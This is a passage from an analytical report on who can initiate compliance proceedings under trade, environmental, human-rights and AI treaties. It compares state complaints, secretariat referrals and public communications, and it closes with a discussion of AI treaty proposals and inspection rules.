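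Now suppose that Belmark is polluting a river it shares only with Arland, and the total harm is the same. Arland would receive the whole benefit of a complaint, which is worth $95 million to it, so it complains. Arland would find a complaint worthwhile once the harm from the river pollution exceeded $10 million, whereas the total harm from the gas would have to exceed $1.9 billion before any one state found a complaint worthwhile.

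Even then, a state might wait for another state to complain. If each state's share were $12 million, complaining would cost Arland $5 million and bring it an expected $6 million. But if Corland complained instead, Arland would get the same expected $6 million without paying anything. Johns and Pelc (2017), in *Free-Riding on Enforcement in the WTO*, model this as a game in which every harmed state decides each period whether to file. A state is more likely to file when its own stake grows and less likely when another state's stake grows. More victims also means more potential complainants, which can make up for the waiting if complaints are cheap, but if they are expensive, the chance that anyone files falls.

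The other explanations change the remaining terms. Hostility and retaliation raise c. Poor evidence can raise c and lower p, and a weak outcome lowers b. If a secretariat would probably have fixed the problem anyway, p is only the extra chance of a fix that the complaint adds, which may be close to zero.

### Trucks, corn and rivers

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is a good place to test the idea that shared harm discourages complaints. It has no prosecutor, so its members enforce the rules by complaining about each other. Any member may complain, even about a measure that does it no harm, and any trade concession the complainant wins must normally go to every other member too.

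In 1998 the United States stopped Canadian trucks carrying cattle and pigs at the border. Only Canada suffered, and it complained within 15 days. American corn subsidies under a 1996 law pushed down the world price, which hurt producers in many countries. Canada eventually challenged the subsidies, but only after 4,025 days, or about eleven years. Both disputes were between the same two governments, so general friendliness between them can't explain such a large difference.

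Two cases are weak evidence, but Johns and Pelc found the same pattern in 360 disputes from 1995 to 2013. Countries took longer to complain when a measure hurt more of them, after controlling for the amount of trade at stake. Their complaints were also more likely to succeed, which makes sense if governments accept the burden of helping everyone only when they have a strong case. More than 90 per cent of disputes affected several countries, yet fewer than 10 per cent had more than one complainant. The data leave out measures that nobody ever challenged, so they may well understate the problem.

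Governments know they can benefit from each other's efforts. In 1994 the United States asked the European Union to help negotiate intellectual property rules with China, and the EU refused. When the Americans reached an agreement the next year, EU negotiators hurried to China to secure the same protection.

The environmental record fits this explanation well. Every known complaint except South Africa's Kyoto complaint was about a neighbour's project. South Africa acted for a bloc, which is a natural way to spread the burden of complaining when many states are harmed. If the committee members who objected to this had prevailed, states would have lost one of the few practical ways to complain about global harm.

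Cases before international courts follow a similar pattern. Bendel and Suedi see an "undeniable increase" in environmental disputes between states there. But two of their four examples are requests for advisory opinions on climate change, which are not disputes between states, and a third concerns a maritime boundary.

Cardesa-Salzmann gives a more cautious account in *Reflections on International Environmental Adjudication*. The International Court of Justice has heard more environmental cases since 2010, but still only a handful, mostly between two states that share a river or other water. Argentina, for example, sued Uruguay over pulp mills on the river between them. The court set up a special chamber for environmental cases after the 1992 UN conference on environment and development, but discontinued it in 2006 after it had received no cases in more than a decade.

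*Whaling in the Antarctic* is the important exception. Australia sued Japan under a multilateral whaling treaty and won in 2014, although Japan's catch in the Southern Ocean had done Australia no particular damage. The inequality fits this case only if b includes things like public feeling about whales. That is reasonable, but it means nobody can calculate b from economic harm alone. It also helped Australia that both states had already accepted the court's jurisdiction.

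### A clear victim and still no complaint

No state is known to have complained about another under the Basel Convention, even though a breach usually has an identifiable victim, so shared harm can't explain the lack of complaints there. *Constitutionalising Secondary Rules in Global Environmental Regimes* (Cardesa-Salzmann, 2012) describes two incidents that show what states did instead.

In August 2006 the ship *Probo Koala*, which had come from Amsterdam, brought toxic waste to Ivory Coast. The waste ended up at several sites around Abidjan, where it killed people and seriously damaged health and the environment. Ivory Coast asked for help from a fund under the Basel Convention instead of taking the case to the convention's committee. The fund paid for a technical commission to assess the damage, but the commission could not establish whether the shipment had been illegal under the convention.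 The Netherlands later gave €1 million to a fund for the response, without accepting responsibility.

In July 2009 Brazilian port officials found containers from Britain that were labelled as recyclable plastic but held hazardous waste. Brazil informed the Basel secretariat and asked Britain for consultations. In August it announced that it would also request consultations at the WTO. By September most of the containers were back in Britain, and the British authorities had begun enforcement action against those responsible.

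Cardesa-Salzmann concludes that states did not regard the Basel procedure as effective. The two incidents support that view, but the governments also had quicker ways to get what they wanted. Ivory Coast needed money and experts, and Brazil needed Britain to take the waste back. A committee that met occasionally and could mostly offer advice would have added little to either effort.

Under the Montreal Protocol, the secretariat's work, rather than bilateral talks, makes complaints between states unnecessary. The secretariat already asks every state over its limit for an explanation, so a government that complained would spend money and goodwill to start the same process. A complaint also would not supply the staff or equipment that many states over their limits lack.

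Voigt and Foster hypothesize that compliance procedures become more suitable than litigation the more widely states share an interest. The Montreal Protocol's long record supports this, but only because somebody other than a state can start a case. If the protocol had relied on complaints between governments, its committee would have had only self-referrals to deal with.

### How hostile is a complaint?

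Negotiators who have explained their opposition to complaints between states have mostly cited confrontation. During the Basel talks in 2000, Australia argued that a right to raise other parties' performance would not fit the mechanism's "consultative, non-confrontational nature". It also objected to securing compliance through threats. After a long and heated debate, the parties adopted a limited right to complain in 2002, but some remained dissatisfied.

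The Paris Agreement does not let states bring complaints against each other. Many governments at first wanted states to be able to refer only themselves, but later accepted that the compliance committee could open cases. Bendel and Suedi interviewed three of the negotiators. One described complaints between states as "impossible to include", and another recalled how much governments disliked having a finger pointed at them. The interviewees also worried that states would misuse the committee to pursue other quarrels. An informal note from the 2017 talks recorded the concern that referrals by others would be redundant.

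Three interviews are a small sample. These are also reasons for not creating a right to complain, and they don't necessarily explain why a government leaves an existing right unused. A government that dislikes being accused may still accuse others when enough is at stake. Australia, for example, took Japan to court over whaling ten years after objecting in the Basel talks.

The strongest evidence that hostility matters comes from the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, which oversees a 1965 human rights treaty. Its procedure for complaints between states had gone unused for over 50 years, according to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, until Qatar and Palestine used it in 2018.

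Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had cut ties with Qatar the year before it complained about them, and the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians was decades old. Governments in that position have little goodwill left to lose, so they risk less by complaining. The 2018 complaints also fit the shared-harm explanation, because Qatar and Palestine were both acting for their own people. The treaty's other parties had a legal interest in stopping racial discrimination too, but none of them complained on behalf of people from other countries.

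Trade disputes show that states don't have to be on bad terms to complain about each other. WTO members had made 631 requests for consultations, the first step in a dispute, by the end of 2024, according to WITA (2026), a trade association in Washington. By comparison, the International Court of Justice opened 201 cases of all kinds between 1947 and September 2025.

Comerma (2026), in *Litigating Rivalry*, collected the 327 WTO complaints made against the United States, the EU, China and Russia between 1995 and September 2025. About 130 came from another of the four. The United States complained about China 23 times, and China complained about the United States 18 times. Allies also complained about each other, with the EU making 35 complaints about the United States and the United States making 20 about the EU.

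Davis, who studied trade disputes in the United States and Japan, found that officials use legal complaints to manage domestic politics without risking a trade war. When an industry wants its government to act, the government can file a WTO case, a response the other side understands. Environment ministries rarely face similar pressure, because few organised industries lose sales when another country files a report late.

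Diplomatic concerns can deter trade complaints too. Officials at Japan's trade ministry told Johns and Pelc that the foreign ministry regularly stopped them from filing cases against China. In a dispute over American cotton subsidies, African producers would not even join another state's case as third parties, because they feared losing foreign aid. Small states that depend on the accused state may therefore not complain in any forum.

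The difference between trade and the environment may persist partly because a complaint draws more attention where complaints are rare. A WTO complaint is one of hundreds, and the accused government has probably filed some of its own. The first complaint in thirty years under the Montreal Protocol would be a notable diplomatic act, and foreign ministries would ask what motivated it. The Basel secretariat faced a similar difficulty before 2008, when any referral would have been the first.

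### Would the accused retaliate?

Bendel and Suedi describe a "boomerang effect", in which the accused state looks for breaches by its accuser, under the same treaty or a different one. Comerma's WTO totals show the main rivals filing complaints against each other, which is consistent with retaliation but could also mean that each side simply had plenty to complain about.

Whatever the reason complaints run in both directions, this has not stopped members from filing them. The Montreal Protocol is another reason to doubt that fear of retaliation keeps states from complaining. Most of its parties have no unresolved compliance problem and could complain with little to fear under the protocol, but none is known to have done so. They may fear retaliation under another treaty, which is very hard to rule out because governments that stay silent for this reason seldom say so.

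### Evidence and a seat at the table

Poor evidence convincingly explains why states rarely complain about hidden breaches. Bendel and Suedi note that when states have sued over obligations owed to everyone, UN investigators or journalists had often already collected the evidence. Nobody has collected such evidence on the unexplained emissions of HFC-23.

Most cases under the Montreal Protocol rest on missing reports or on figures the accused state supplied itself, so another government would need almost no effort to gather evidence. Something other than the difficulty of gathering evidence must explain the absence of complaints there.

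It is also doubtful that many governments stay away because they expect no role after filing. Montreal lets both states join the committee's discussion, yet no state has used its complaint route. Complainants do fare badly under some procedures. Under Stockholm, for instance, a state must show that it is or may be affected before it complains, but Bendel and Suedi cite criticism that it then has no part in the proceedings. Espoo allowed Romania to argue its case at a hearing, which might have encouraged later complainants.

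Any WTO member with a substantial interest in a dispute can join as a third party and gain entry to talks that are otherwise private. Johns and Pelc (2013), in *Fear of Crowds in WTO Disputes*, point out that joining takes little effort, but members rarely do it even when they have something at stake. Their model suggests this is because extra participants make the dispute more likely to end in litigation, so a state that wants a quick settlement may do better to stay out.

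### Do weak outcomes put states off?

The 2018 discrimination complaints show how little a complainant may get. The committee said in 2019 that it could not yet take decisions because the cases were legally complex and it lacked resources. Qatar ended its case against Saudi Arabia by agreement in 2022 and its case against the Emirates in January 2023, as UN News' *Resolution of ‘racism’ complaint brought by Qatar against UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2023) reports. In January 2021 the Gulf states had already agreed to end their wider dispute, so the reconciliation probably led to the settlement of the complaints rather than resulting from them.

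Palestine's complaint against Israel would not encourage a government considering its own. Palestine waited more than six years for the conciliation commission's report, which came out in August 2024 and which UN (2024) describes as the final stage of the procedure. In December 2025 the committee was still calling on other states to act on the conclusions, according to Scoop's *State Of Palestine V Israel* (2025).

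A comparison of two environmental treaties suggests that stronger measures do not attract more complaints. Espoo has had more complaints than Montreal, even though the Montreal parties have gone as far as suspending trade with North Korea, while the Espoo parties gave Ukraine only a declaration and a caution.

The WTO offers a more direct test, because its rulings became weaker when its appeal court, the Appellate Body, stopped working at the end of 2019. The United States had blocked new appointments to it. A state that loses a case can now often prevent a final ruling by appealing, since the Appellate Body can't hear the appeal. The EU, China and some other members have agreed on a substitute appeal process for disputes among themselves.

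Complaints about the four powers in Comerma's data fell from 51 in 2016–2020 to 30 between 2021 and September 2025. The whole decline came from complaints about the United States, which fell from 32 to 9, while complaints about the other three rose slightly, from 19 to 21. The first Trump administration's tariffs had produced a wave of cases against the United States before 2021, so some fall was likely anyway. The overall decline is therefore not good evidence that weak outcomes discourage complaints.

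The number of WTO complaints then recovered, and in 2025 it was the highest since 2019, according to *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026). Six of the complaints concerned new American tariffs. China also filed two against India, the first WTO disputes between the two countries. Governments evidently still see some value in complaining even when they can't count on a final ruling, perhaps because a complaint gives them leverage in negotiations or shows an industry at home that they are doing something.

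Weak outcomes probably matter most when the complaining state has little to gain. In the run-up to a WTO dispute, the average complainant's exports of the affected goods fall by about $56 million, so an exporter's government may have tens of millions of dollars at stake. It can accept a poor chance of success and still come out ahead of legal costs in the low millions, but a government that would receive only 1/190 of a global benefit can't.

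### Could an unused right still work?

Some states may comply because they know that others could complain. If Arland warns Belmark privately and Belmark cleans up the river, no complaint reaches the committee. A lack of cases therefore doesn't show whether the right to complain encourages compliance or is ignored.

The inequality limits where this argument applies. Belmark will take the warning seriously only if it believes Arland would gain from carrying it out. That is plausible on a shared river, but much less so when the harm is spread over 190 states, each of which would rather another state complained. Deterrence is therefore more likely under Espoo, where states have complained, than under Montreal.

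Past rulings also seem to make early settlement more likely in later disputes. Research that Comerma cites found this effect at the WTO, where earlier rulings give both sides a better idea of who would win. A right that nobody has used produces no rulings, so it can't have this effect.

Even a good record of early settlements can be hard to interpret. By the end of 2024, the WTO had received 631 requests for consultations and set up 376 panels, so many disputes never reached a panel. Some of the governments complained about will have changed their policies, and some complainants will have given up. In *The Politics of International Oversight*, Fjelstul and Carrubba raise this problem for the European Union, where governments can negotiate before a case goes to court. Comerma's count of resolved disputes has a similar limitation because it includes withdrawn complaints.

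Environmental treaty bodies don't have even this much information, but they could collect some of it. If governments sent the secretariat a copy of the notice that Basel requires before a complaint, and later reported the outcome, researchers could see how often a warning was enough. Diplomatic papers might also show whether officials mentioned a committee when they asked a neighbour to change its behaviour. Brazil publicly threatened to take its dispute with Britain to the WTO, not to the Basel committee, so the quick return of the containers is not evidence that the Basel complaint route deters anyone.

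The Stockholm Convention's parties agreed on a right to complain only in 2023, so researchers can test whether it deters breaches as states respond to it. A general improvement in compliance since then would be weak evidence of deterrence, because the committee also gained the power to raise questions itself. Stronger evidence would be a decline mainly in breaches that harm an identifiable neighbour and that the committee would be unlikely to notice in states' reports.

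## What changes when members of the public can start a case?

A committee receives many more cases when the public can write to it, and most of them concern breaches that other governments have little reason to raise. Under the Aarhus Convention, the public has sent more than a hundred communications for every complaint one state has made about another. The drawbacks are long delays, a shortage of money and resistance from some of the governments that face the most cases.

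### Who can write to the Aarhus committee?

The Aarhus rules, published in UNECE's *Review of Compliance* (2004), allow "one or more members of the public" to complain about any party, starting a year after it joins. The rules have no standing requirement, so complainants need not have suffered harm or live in the country concerned. Austrian, Czech and German groups complained together in 2016 about the Czech nuclear plant at Dukovany, according to Schneider and Andrusevych. Individuals have complained about litter in Britain and a rowing stadium in Denmark.

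The committee can also reject a communication that is incompatible with the convention or the committee's rules. Communications cannot be anonymous, but anyone who fears harassment can ask the committee to keep their identity secret, and it must then withhold it from all states. The accused government has five months to reply, and the committee may hold a hearing.

Under the rules, the committee only "should" take domestic remedies into account, but it has turned away people who had not exhausted them. Landmark Chambers' *The compliance committee and the exhaustion of domestic remedies* describes a case in which the committee refused a communication because an ombudsman was still handling the complaint and the complainant had not shown that they had completed any other remedy.

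The committee seems to take up nearly two-thirds of the cases it receives. Its case numbers had reached 216 by October 2025, according to UNECE's *Annotated provisional agenda for the eighty-eighth meeting* (2025). The committee had adopted more than 90 findings by March 2025 and ten more by the autumn, and another 39 cases were pending, so it had taken up about 140. This is a rough estimate, because the committee could still reject some of the pending cases and complainants may have withdrawn some of the others.

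### Breaches that no other state would raise

Most communications concern how a government treats people within its borders. A Bulgarian group complained that non-governmental organisations had to pay more than five times as much as sole traders or public authorities to bring a final court appeal. WWF Germany complained about a German law that kept environmental groups out of court unless they had open membership and gave every member full voting rights. The committee found a breach in both cases.

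Neither rule harmed a neighbouring government. In the inequality from the previous section, b is close to zero for every other state, so none would complain even if complaining were easy. The treaty's secretariat would also struggle to find such breaches, since a government is unlikely to report its own court fees as a violation. Clement's tally of cases up to October 2024 includes no secretariat referrals, whereas the Montreal Protocol's secretariat starts most of that treaty's cases.

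The public also raises problems that cross borders, sometimes before governments do. The Aarhus committee received a communication about the Ostrovets nuclear plant in 2009, six years before Lithuania complained. That communication concerned the Belarusian public's rights, while Lithuania acted for its own citizens.

A similar case, between friendlier neighbours, concerned the Spanish nuclear plant at Almaraz, less than 100 kilometres from Portugal. Spain extended the plant's operating life in 2020 without consulting the public in either country. A Portuguese political party, rather than the Portuguese government, took the matter to the committee, though the government may have raised its concerns elsewhere.

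Several of the committee's findings have led to changes in the law. Bechtel credits them with helping environmental groups challenge EU institutions and German authorities, improving public participation in Czech impact assessments and establishing limits on legal costs in Britain. *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations* describes two sets of EU reforms, in 2021 and 2025, as responses to the findings.

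The claim that the public finds breaches states ignore therefore holds up well under Aarhus. But Aarhus gives rights directly to the public, and people know when an official has refused them a document or a court has turned them away. They would have no such advantage in tracing HFC-23 emissions to a factory or checking a government's customs figures.

### The same right under other treaties

The Protocol on Water and Health has almost the same rules as Aarhus, but there is little sign that the public uses them. UNECE's *Annotated provisional agenda for the twenty-seventh meeting* (2026) set aside a total of fifteen minutes for cases from states, the secretariat and the public, and listed no specific cases. The committee also planned to discuss how to make its procedure better known.

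Earlier cases may not appear on a single agenda, but the contrast with the 39 communications pending under Aarhus is large. The protocol's committee spends much of its time checking whether states have set and reported on targets for water and sanitation. A resident is less likely to notice a missing target than a refused request for information. The committee for a separate Aarhus protocol on pollution registers had also received no communications by March 2020.

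Escazú would be a better comparison, but its rules date only from 2022, so it is too early to compare results. Even a complaint filed that year would be only about four years old, and the Aarhus committee now often takes longer than that. The Paris Agreement can't be used for comparison because its negotiators deliberately gave the public no way to start a case, as *State-to-State Procedures before Environmental Compliance Committees* notes.

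### Indirect routes

Under the Espoo Convention, the public can only send information to the committee, which may then open a case on its own initiative. The committee can act on information from any source, so the number of cases it opens this way doesn't show how many began with information from the public.

In 2021 the Aarhus parties created another indirect route, a special rapporteur on environmental defenders, for people who suffer reprisals. The convention forbids states to penalise, persecute or harass anyone for exercising their rights under it. Michel Forst, a French human rights expert, has held the post since 2022. He takes complaints from defenders or from people acting with their consent, as ISHR's *The Aarhus Convention mechanisms* explains. According to the legal scholars Barritt and Leino-Sandberg, he can write to the government, publicise the case or issue a protection measure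 that requires the state to stop the reprisals.

Forst can also refer a state to the compliance committee, but he seems to have done so only once by November 2025. The committee's March 2025 agenda listed no referral from him, and its November agenda listed one, about the United Kingdom. By contrast, he was dealing with more than 100 complaints in mid-2026, according to Martins in *Aarhus Convention*.

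He may refer few cases because letters and publicity are quicker. The committee was also still working out how to handle referrals. The Council of the EU's *Notice of meeting and provisional agenda* (2026) shows that the committee's procedure was only a proposal that June. The EU and its member states wanted the committee to be able to dismiss referrals that were not urgent.

The Bulgarian case shows why defenders might need a faster route. It concerned court fees, and also politicians and officials who had called environmentalists "green Jihadists" and proposed deporting one of them "in a box van". The committee took seven years from the complaint to find that Bulgaria had failed to protect people exercising their rights.

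### Do complaints cluster in open societies?

A common objection to letting the public start cases is that most will be against states where people are free to complain and have lawyers to help them. The Aarhus Convention's record supports this objection much more strongly now than in its early years.

Schneider and Andrusevych's collection covers 96 findings on communications from the public. The collection is selective but includes most of the findings the committee has adopted on such communications. The table groups them by the year of the complaint, adds the 39 cases pending in November 2025, and counts joint cases once.

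| Year of complaint | Cases | About former Soviet states outside the EU | About the UK or Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2009 | 29 | 11 (38%) | 4 (14%) |
| 2010–2014 | 45 | 5 (11%) | 11 (24%) |
| 2015–2021 | 22 | 2 (9%) | 3 (14%) |
| Pending in November 2025 | 39 | 1 (3%) | 11 (28%) |

Three of the first six cases in the collection were about Kazakhstan, and another was about Turkmenistan, one of the most closed states in the region. More than a third of the cases from the first six years concerned former Soviet states outside the EU. By November 2025 only one pending case did, about Ukraine. Neither the collection nor the pending list includes a case about Azerbaijan, Kyrgyzstan or Tajikistan.

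Part of this shift reflects when parties joined, since the EU itself became one only in 2005. But the arrival of new western members can't explain why cases about former Soviet states also fell, from eleven to five and then to two. Better compliance could explain the fall, although the parties' move to suspend Belarus's rights over its treatment of activists is evidence against this. People in some of these countries may have become more afraid to complain, or may have concluded that a finding would change little.

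Openness doesn't explain the whole pattern either. Ireland had seven pending cases, while Italy had two and France had one, although both have more than ten times Ireland's population. Organised groups probably account for some of the difference. One Irish group, Right to Know, supported its complaint with statistics on information requests and appeals.

Some clusters also reflect a problem that a government has not fixed. Four closely related British communications in the collection deal mainly with the cost and fairness of going to court. There might have been fewer if Britain had solved that problem after the first communication.

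The number of cases is therefore a poor guide to which states comply best. States with closed societies can still face complaints from the public, because groups can complain about a foreign state, as the Austrian and German groups did about Dukovany. The secretariat could also refer states with closed societies to the committee, but it appears not to have used this power.

### A long queue and little money

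Aarhus cases now take much longer than they did in 2005, when the committee decided Romania's complaint about the Danube canal within months. Of nine complaints from 2016, the committee decided six within about five years and a seventh in 2025, and two were still pending that November. Eleven findings from 2025 came four to nine years after the complaints, with a median of seven, counting by calendar year. The oldest pending case, about Ireland, dated from 2014.

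The committee's workload grew because old cases piled up and it had to check whether states were acting on earlier findings. In November 2025 it was following up eighteen decisions about individual parties. Judging by the case numbers, new communications fell from about eleven a year up to the end of 2015 to about eight a year over the following decade.

The committee's nine members are unpaid. Two full-time staff supported them in early 2025, but by mid-2026 the committee was about to have only part of one person's time, according to *Call for action to address critical funding needed* (2026), a letter from environmental groups. In *Ten years a chair*, Ebbesson (2025) writes that the main concern from a decade of leading the committee is the failure to provide timely reviews.

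Contributions to the convention are voluntary, and in November 2025 the parties decided to keep them voluntary. Only about $20,000 was then available for 2026. By 22 June 2026, 28 of the 48 parties had not paid their contributions for the year. By the letter's calculation, Germany had fallen $356,713 short of a proposed scale of payments, and the United Kingdom $292,183.

Martins argues that governments are withholding money because they dislike the findings against them, but the payment record doesn't show a clear link. Ireland had the most pending cases, yet it was among the best contributors for 2025, according to the letter. Turkmenistan, whose only case in the collection dates from 2004, has not paid since 2013. The secretariat has also blamed the wider shortage of cash at the United Nations.

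Whatever the motive, the shortage affects complainants more than governments, because a government under review can usually keep its policy in place while it waits, and the project at issue may be finished before the committee decides.

### The dispute over Britain's withdrawal bill

In 2017 the committee received a communication about public consultation on the European Union (Withdrawal) Bill, which kept EU rules in British law after the UK left the EU. The committee adopted its findings in October 2025, seven years after the bill became law and weeks before the parties were due to meet. Some governments said they needed more time to study the findings.

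The EU had prepared for this argument. The Council of the EU's *Draft position paper of the EU and its Member States* proposed that the parties consider only findings they had received at least nine or twelve months before a meeting. This proposal would have delayed some or all of the decisions about eight countries, including Bulgaria, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom.

Accounts of the meeting differ on who proposed what. According to the Council of the EU's *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025), the EU and its members suggested moving recent findings to an extraordinary meeting in 2026. Day writes in *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance* that Britain first wanted to postpone the findings about every country for four years. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg also attribute the proposal to Britain, with EU support.

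The committee's chair, Áine Ryall, replied that it had met every deadline, "at enormous cost". The same timetable had applied at the previous six meetings. Another member, Eleanor Sharpston, argued that the parties could change the rules for future meetings but not for findings already before them. The EU then changed its position, but Britain did not.

The parties postponed only the decision about the United Kingdom. They normally act by consensus, so it is hard to adopt a finding when the state concerned objects. The United Kingdom also refused to endorse findings on the cost of environmental lawsuits, and it reserved its position on any new interpretations in the decisions about other countries. It argued that endorsing the findings would cause "constitutional upheaval". In July 2026, Schneider and Andrusevych still listed the withdrawal bill findings as the only findings the parties had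 not endorsed.

Governments reasonably complained that they had only a few weeks to assess a finding on how a state must consult people about draft laws, which could affect every party. But the committee had followed the parties' own timetable, and the parties had left it without enough staff to work faster.

The committee's independence also came into question at the same meeting, when the European Commission nominated one of its own legal officials as a member. The committee had long avoided having current government officials as members. The Commission gave way after objections from Ryall, Norway, Switzerland and environmental groups.

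A government that refuses to endorse a finding may still act on it later. The EU insisted on postponing findings about its own state aid decisions in 2021, then reformed the relevant rules in 2025. Britain could do something similar, though it is much too late to change the withdrawal bill itself.

The parties also agreed to review the compliance procedure. In June 2026 the EU and its member states backed a British suggestion to keep open the option of revising the 2002 decision that set up the committee, according to the Council of the EU's *Thirtieth meeting of the Working Group of the Parties* (2026). They called the committee a cornerstone of the convention and said the outcome of the review was still open. The 2002 decision also contains the public's right to complain, so a revision could narrow that right.

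## Who could start proceedings under existing and proposed AI agreements?

The Council of Europe's convention on AI imposes legal duties but sets up no compliance committee. The United States and China have agreed only to create a channel for incidents. Neither arrangement gives anyone a way to start a compliance case. Detailed rules on who can accuse whom appear in proposals, including two drafts linked to a research institute that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

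### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its framework convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires parties to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Each party must report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the convention to public authorities and private companies. The Conference chooses the format. The convention sets no consequence for a late or empty report, so it has no equivalent of the Paris Agreement's automatic trigger for compliance proceedings.

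The parties also consult each other at the Conference, where they can identify "any problems" and recommend how to interpret and apply the convention. A government worried about another's conduct could presumably raise it there, but it can't call a meeting by itself. The organisation's Secretary General convenes the Conference when necessary, and must do so if a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers (the member governments' decision-making body) requests it.

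If two parties disagree about what the convention requires, they must try to settle it through negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, including the Conference. An accused state can therefore refuse anything more demanding than talks.

Individuals have to complain to national authorities. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) says that people whose rights an AI system has violated need an effective way to do this, and that public interest groups may sometimes complain if national law allows it. Each party must also have an independent body to oversee compliance. If Belmark's police misuse face recognition, a resident can complain to Belmark's regulator but not to the Conference. If Belmark is a member of the Council of Europe, the resident might also have a case before the European Court of Human Rights, under a different treaty.

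The convention also leaves out much of what rival governments would most want to check about each other. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It generally excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A secret military training run would fall outside the convention even if it had a committee to receive reports of such cases.

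The convention was not in force at the last available count. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). In October the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and no other ratification (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The United States, Britain and Japan have signed, but China has not.

The convention will enter into force only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts toward the five but not toward the three, so four more are needed, at least three of them from member states. If all four arrived on 15 December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027, and the first reports would not be due until spring 2029.

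The AI convention's parties could still create a compliance procedure later, as the Basel Convention's parties did. They have a year after the AI convention enters into force to adopt their rules of procedure, but they need consensus, so a single government could keep a compliance procedure out of those rules.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials on 20 September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out export controls on chips and that China had not yet said whether it accepted.

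*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Both can be right if the channel is a political commitment rather than a treaty, which seems the best reading.

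The purpose became somewhat clearer on 10 November, when Bessent described a channel for rapid warnings about serious incidents. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), a wider dialogue on superintelligence would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep humans in control of them. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that each side should be able to warn promptly of incidents involving its own models.

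The US and China had not publicly explained who would staff their AI incident channel, how serious an incident would have to be, or what would happen after an alert. The White House had expected the next high-level exchange by November, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence' dialogue* (2026). The talks were still due on 17 November. It is unclear whether the two governments met before the end of the month or have settled any of these points.

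A government that warns another about one of its own models is giving a notification, which slightly resembles a self-referral but starts no compliance proceedings. Suppose one of Belmark's models breaks into computer networks abroad and Belmark alerts Arland. Arland can then protect its systems, but no committee asks whether Belmark broke a rule, because the two governments have announced neither a committee nor a rule for it to apply. The alert does not admit a breach or give Arland a right to an explanation or an inspection.

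If Arland hears nothing, it also can't tell whether Belmark has had no serious incident or has decided not to mention one. The Basel secretariat had the same problem with import bans. An agreed threshold and deadline would help, because a state that missed the deadline would be breaching a specific obligation, but someone would still have to discover the incident first.

### A draft treaty with inspections

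*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which shows how governments might prevent this. The drafters say they are not policymakers or well versed in international law, and that many of their numbers are guesses.

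The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs) and limits further training of an existing model to 10²³ FLOP. States must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency. A run may go ahead if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend this deadline. Any set of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility that the agency monitors.

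Suppose Arland's satellites pick up unusual heat from a warehouse in Belmark that Belmark has not declared. Under Article X of the draft, any party can ask the agency for a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. Arland needs credible information, but it does not have to consult Belmark first or show that the warehouse harms it. In this respect the draft is closer to Montreal and Kyoto than to the later environmental treaties.

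Arland's request goes to the agency's Executive Council. The council can also act without a request from any state, using analysis from an agency division that collects whistleblower reports and intelligence from governments. The council may ask for more information, including from states outside the treaty. It may also propose an inspection or drop the matter.

An inspection needs eight votes, a majority of the council's 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have a seat but no veto, and the other ten are elected. If the United States, Britain and France wanted to inspect a site in China, they would still need five other members to agree. Unlike the Montreal Protocol's rules, the draft's rules do not stop a member from taking part in a decision about itself.

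Once the agency calls for the inspection, Belmark has 24 hours to open the warehouse. During that time, officials from the agency or a party may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both Belmark and Arland must approve the inspectors, who are agency officials. Belmark could try to stall by rejecting every name, but the agency is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors, which should make stalling harder. It is unclear who would approve the team in Arland's place if the case had begun with the agency's own analysis.

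The inspectors tell the council only what is relevant to the treaty. The council can then report a compliance problem to the conference of all the parties.

The agency can carry out at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, unless a majority of the council changes the limit. The Montreal committee, by comparison, is not known to have made any investigative visits. But 20 inspections would not be enough to search a large country at random. The inspections would depend on good tips, because three ordinary AI servers with eight H100s each exceed the 16-chip limit and would fit in a small room.

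Proceedings also need to move quickly enough to stop a training run before it finishes. At half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A hidden cluster of 800, which would cost roughly $25 million at the same price per chip, would need about a month. The cluster would breach the treaty as soon as Belmark assembled it outside a declared facility, so an early tip could still stop the run. But the 24-hour limit applies only to the last step. *Article X* sets no deadline for the council's decision, so if the council argued for a month, the training could finish before inspectors arrived. A Montreal complaint can take six months to reach the committee, which would be far too long in this case.

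The draft also requires a kind of self-referral. A state that discovers a training run on its territory that exceeds the limit must halt it and report it to the agency, and the run can resume only with the agency's approval. If a government knew about a run and kept quiet, the agency can cite the failure to report as a second breach, but the duty to report does not help the agency find out about the run.

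### A council of two

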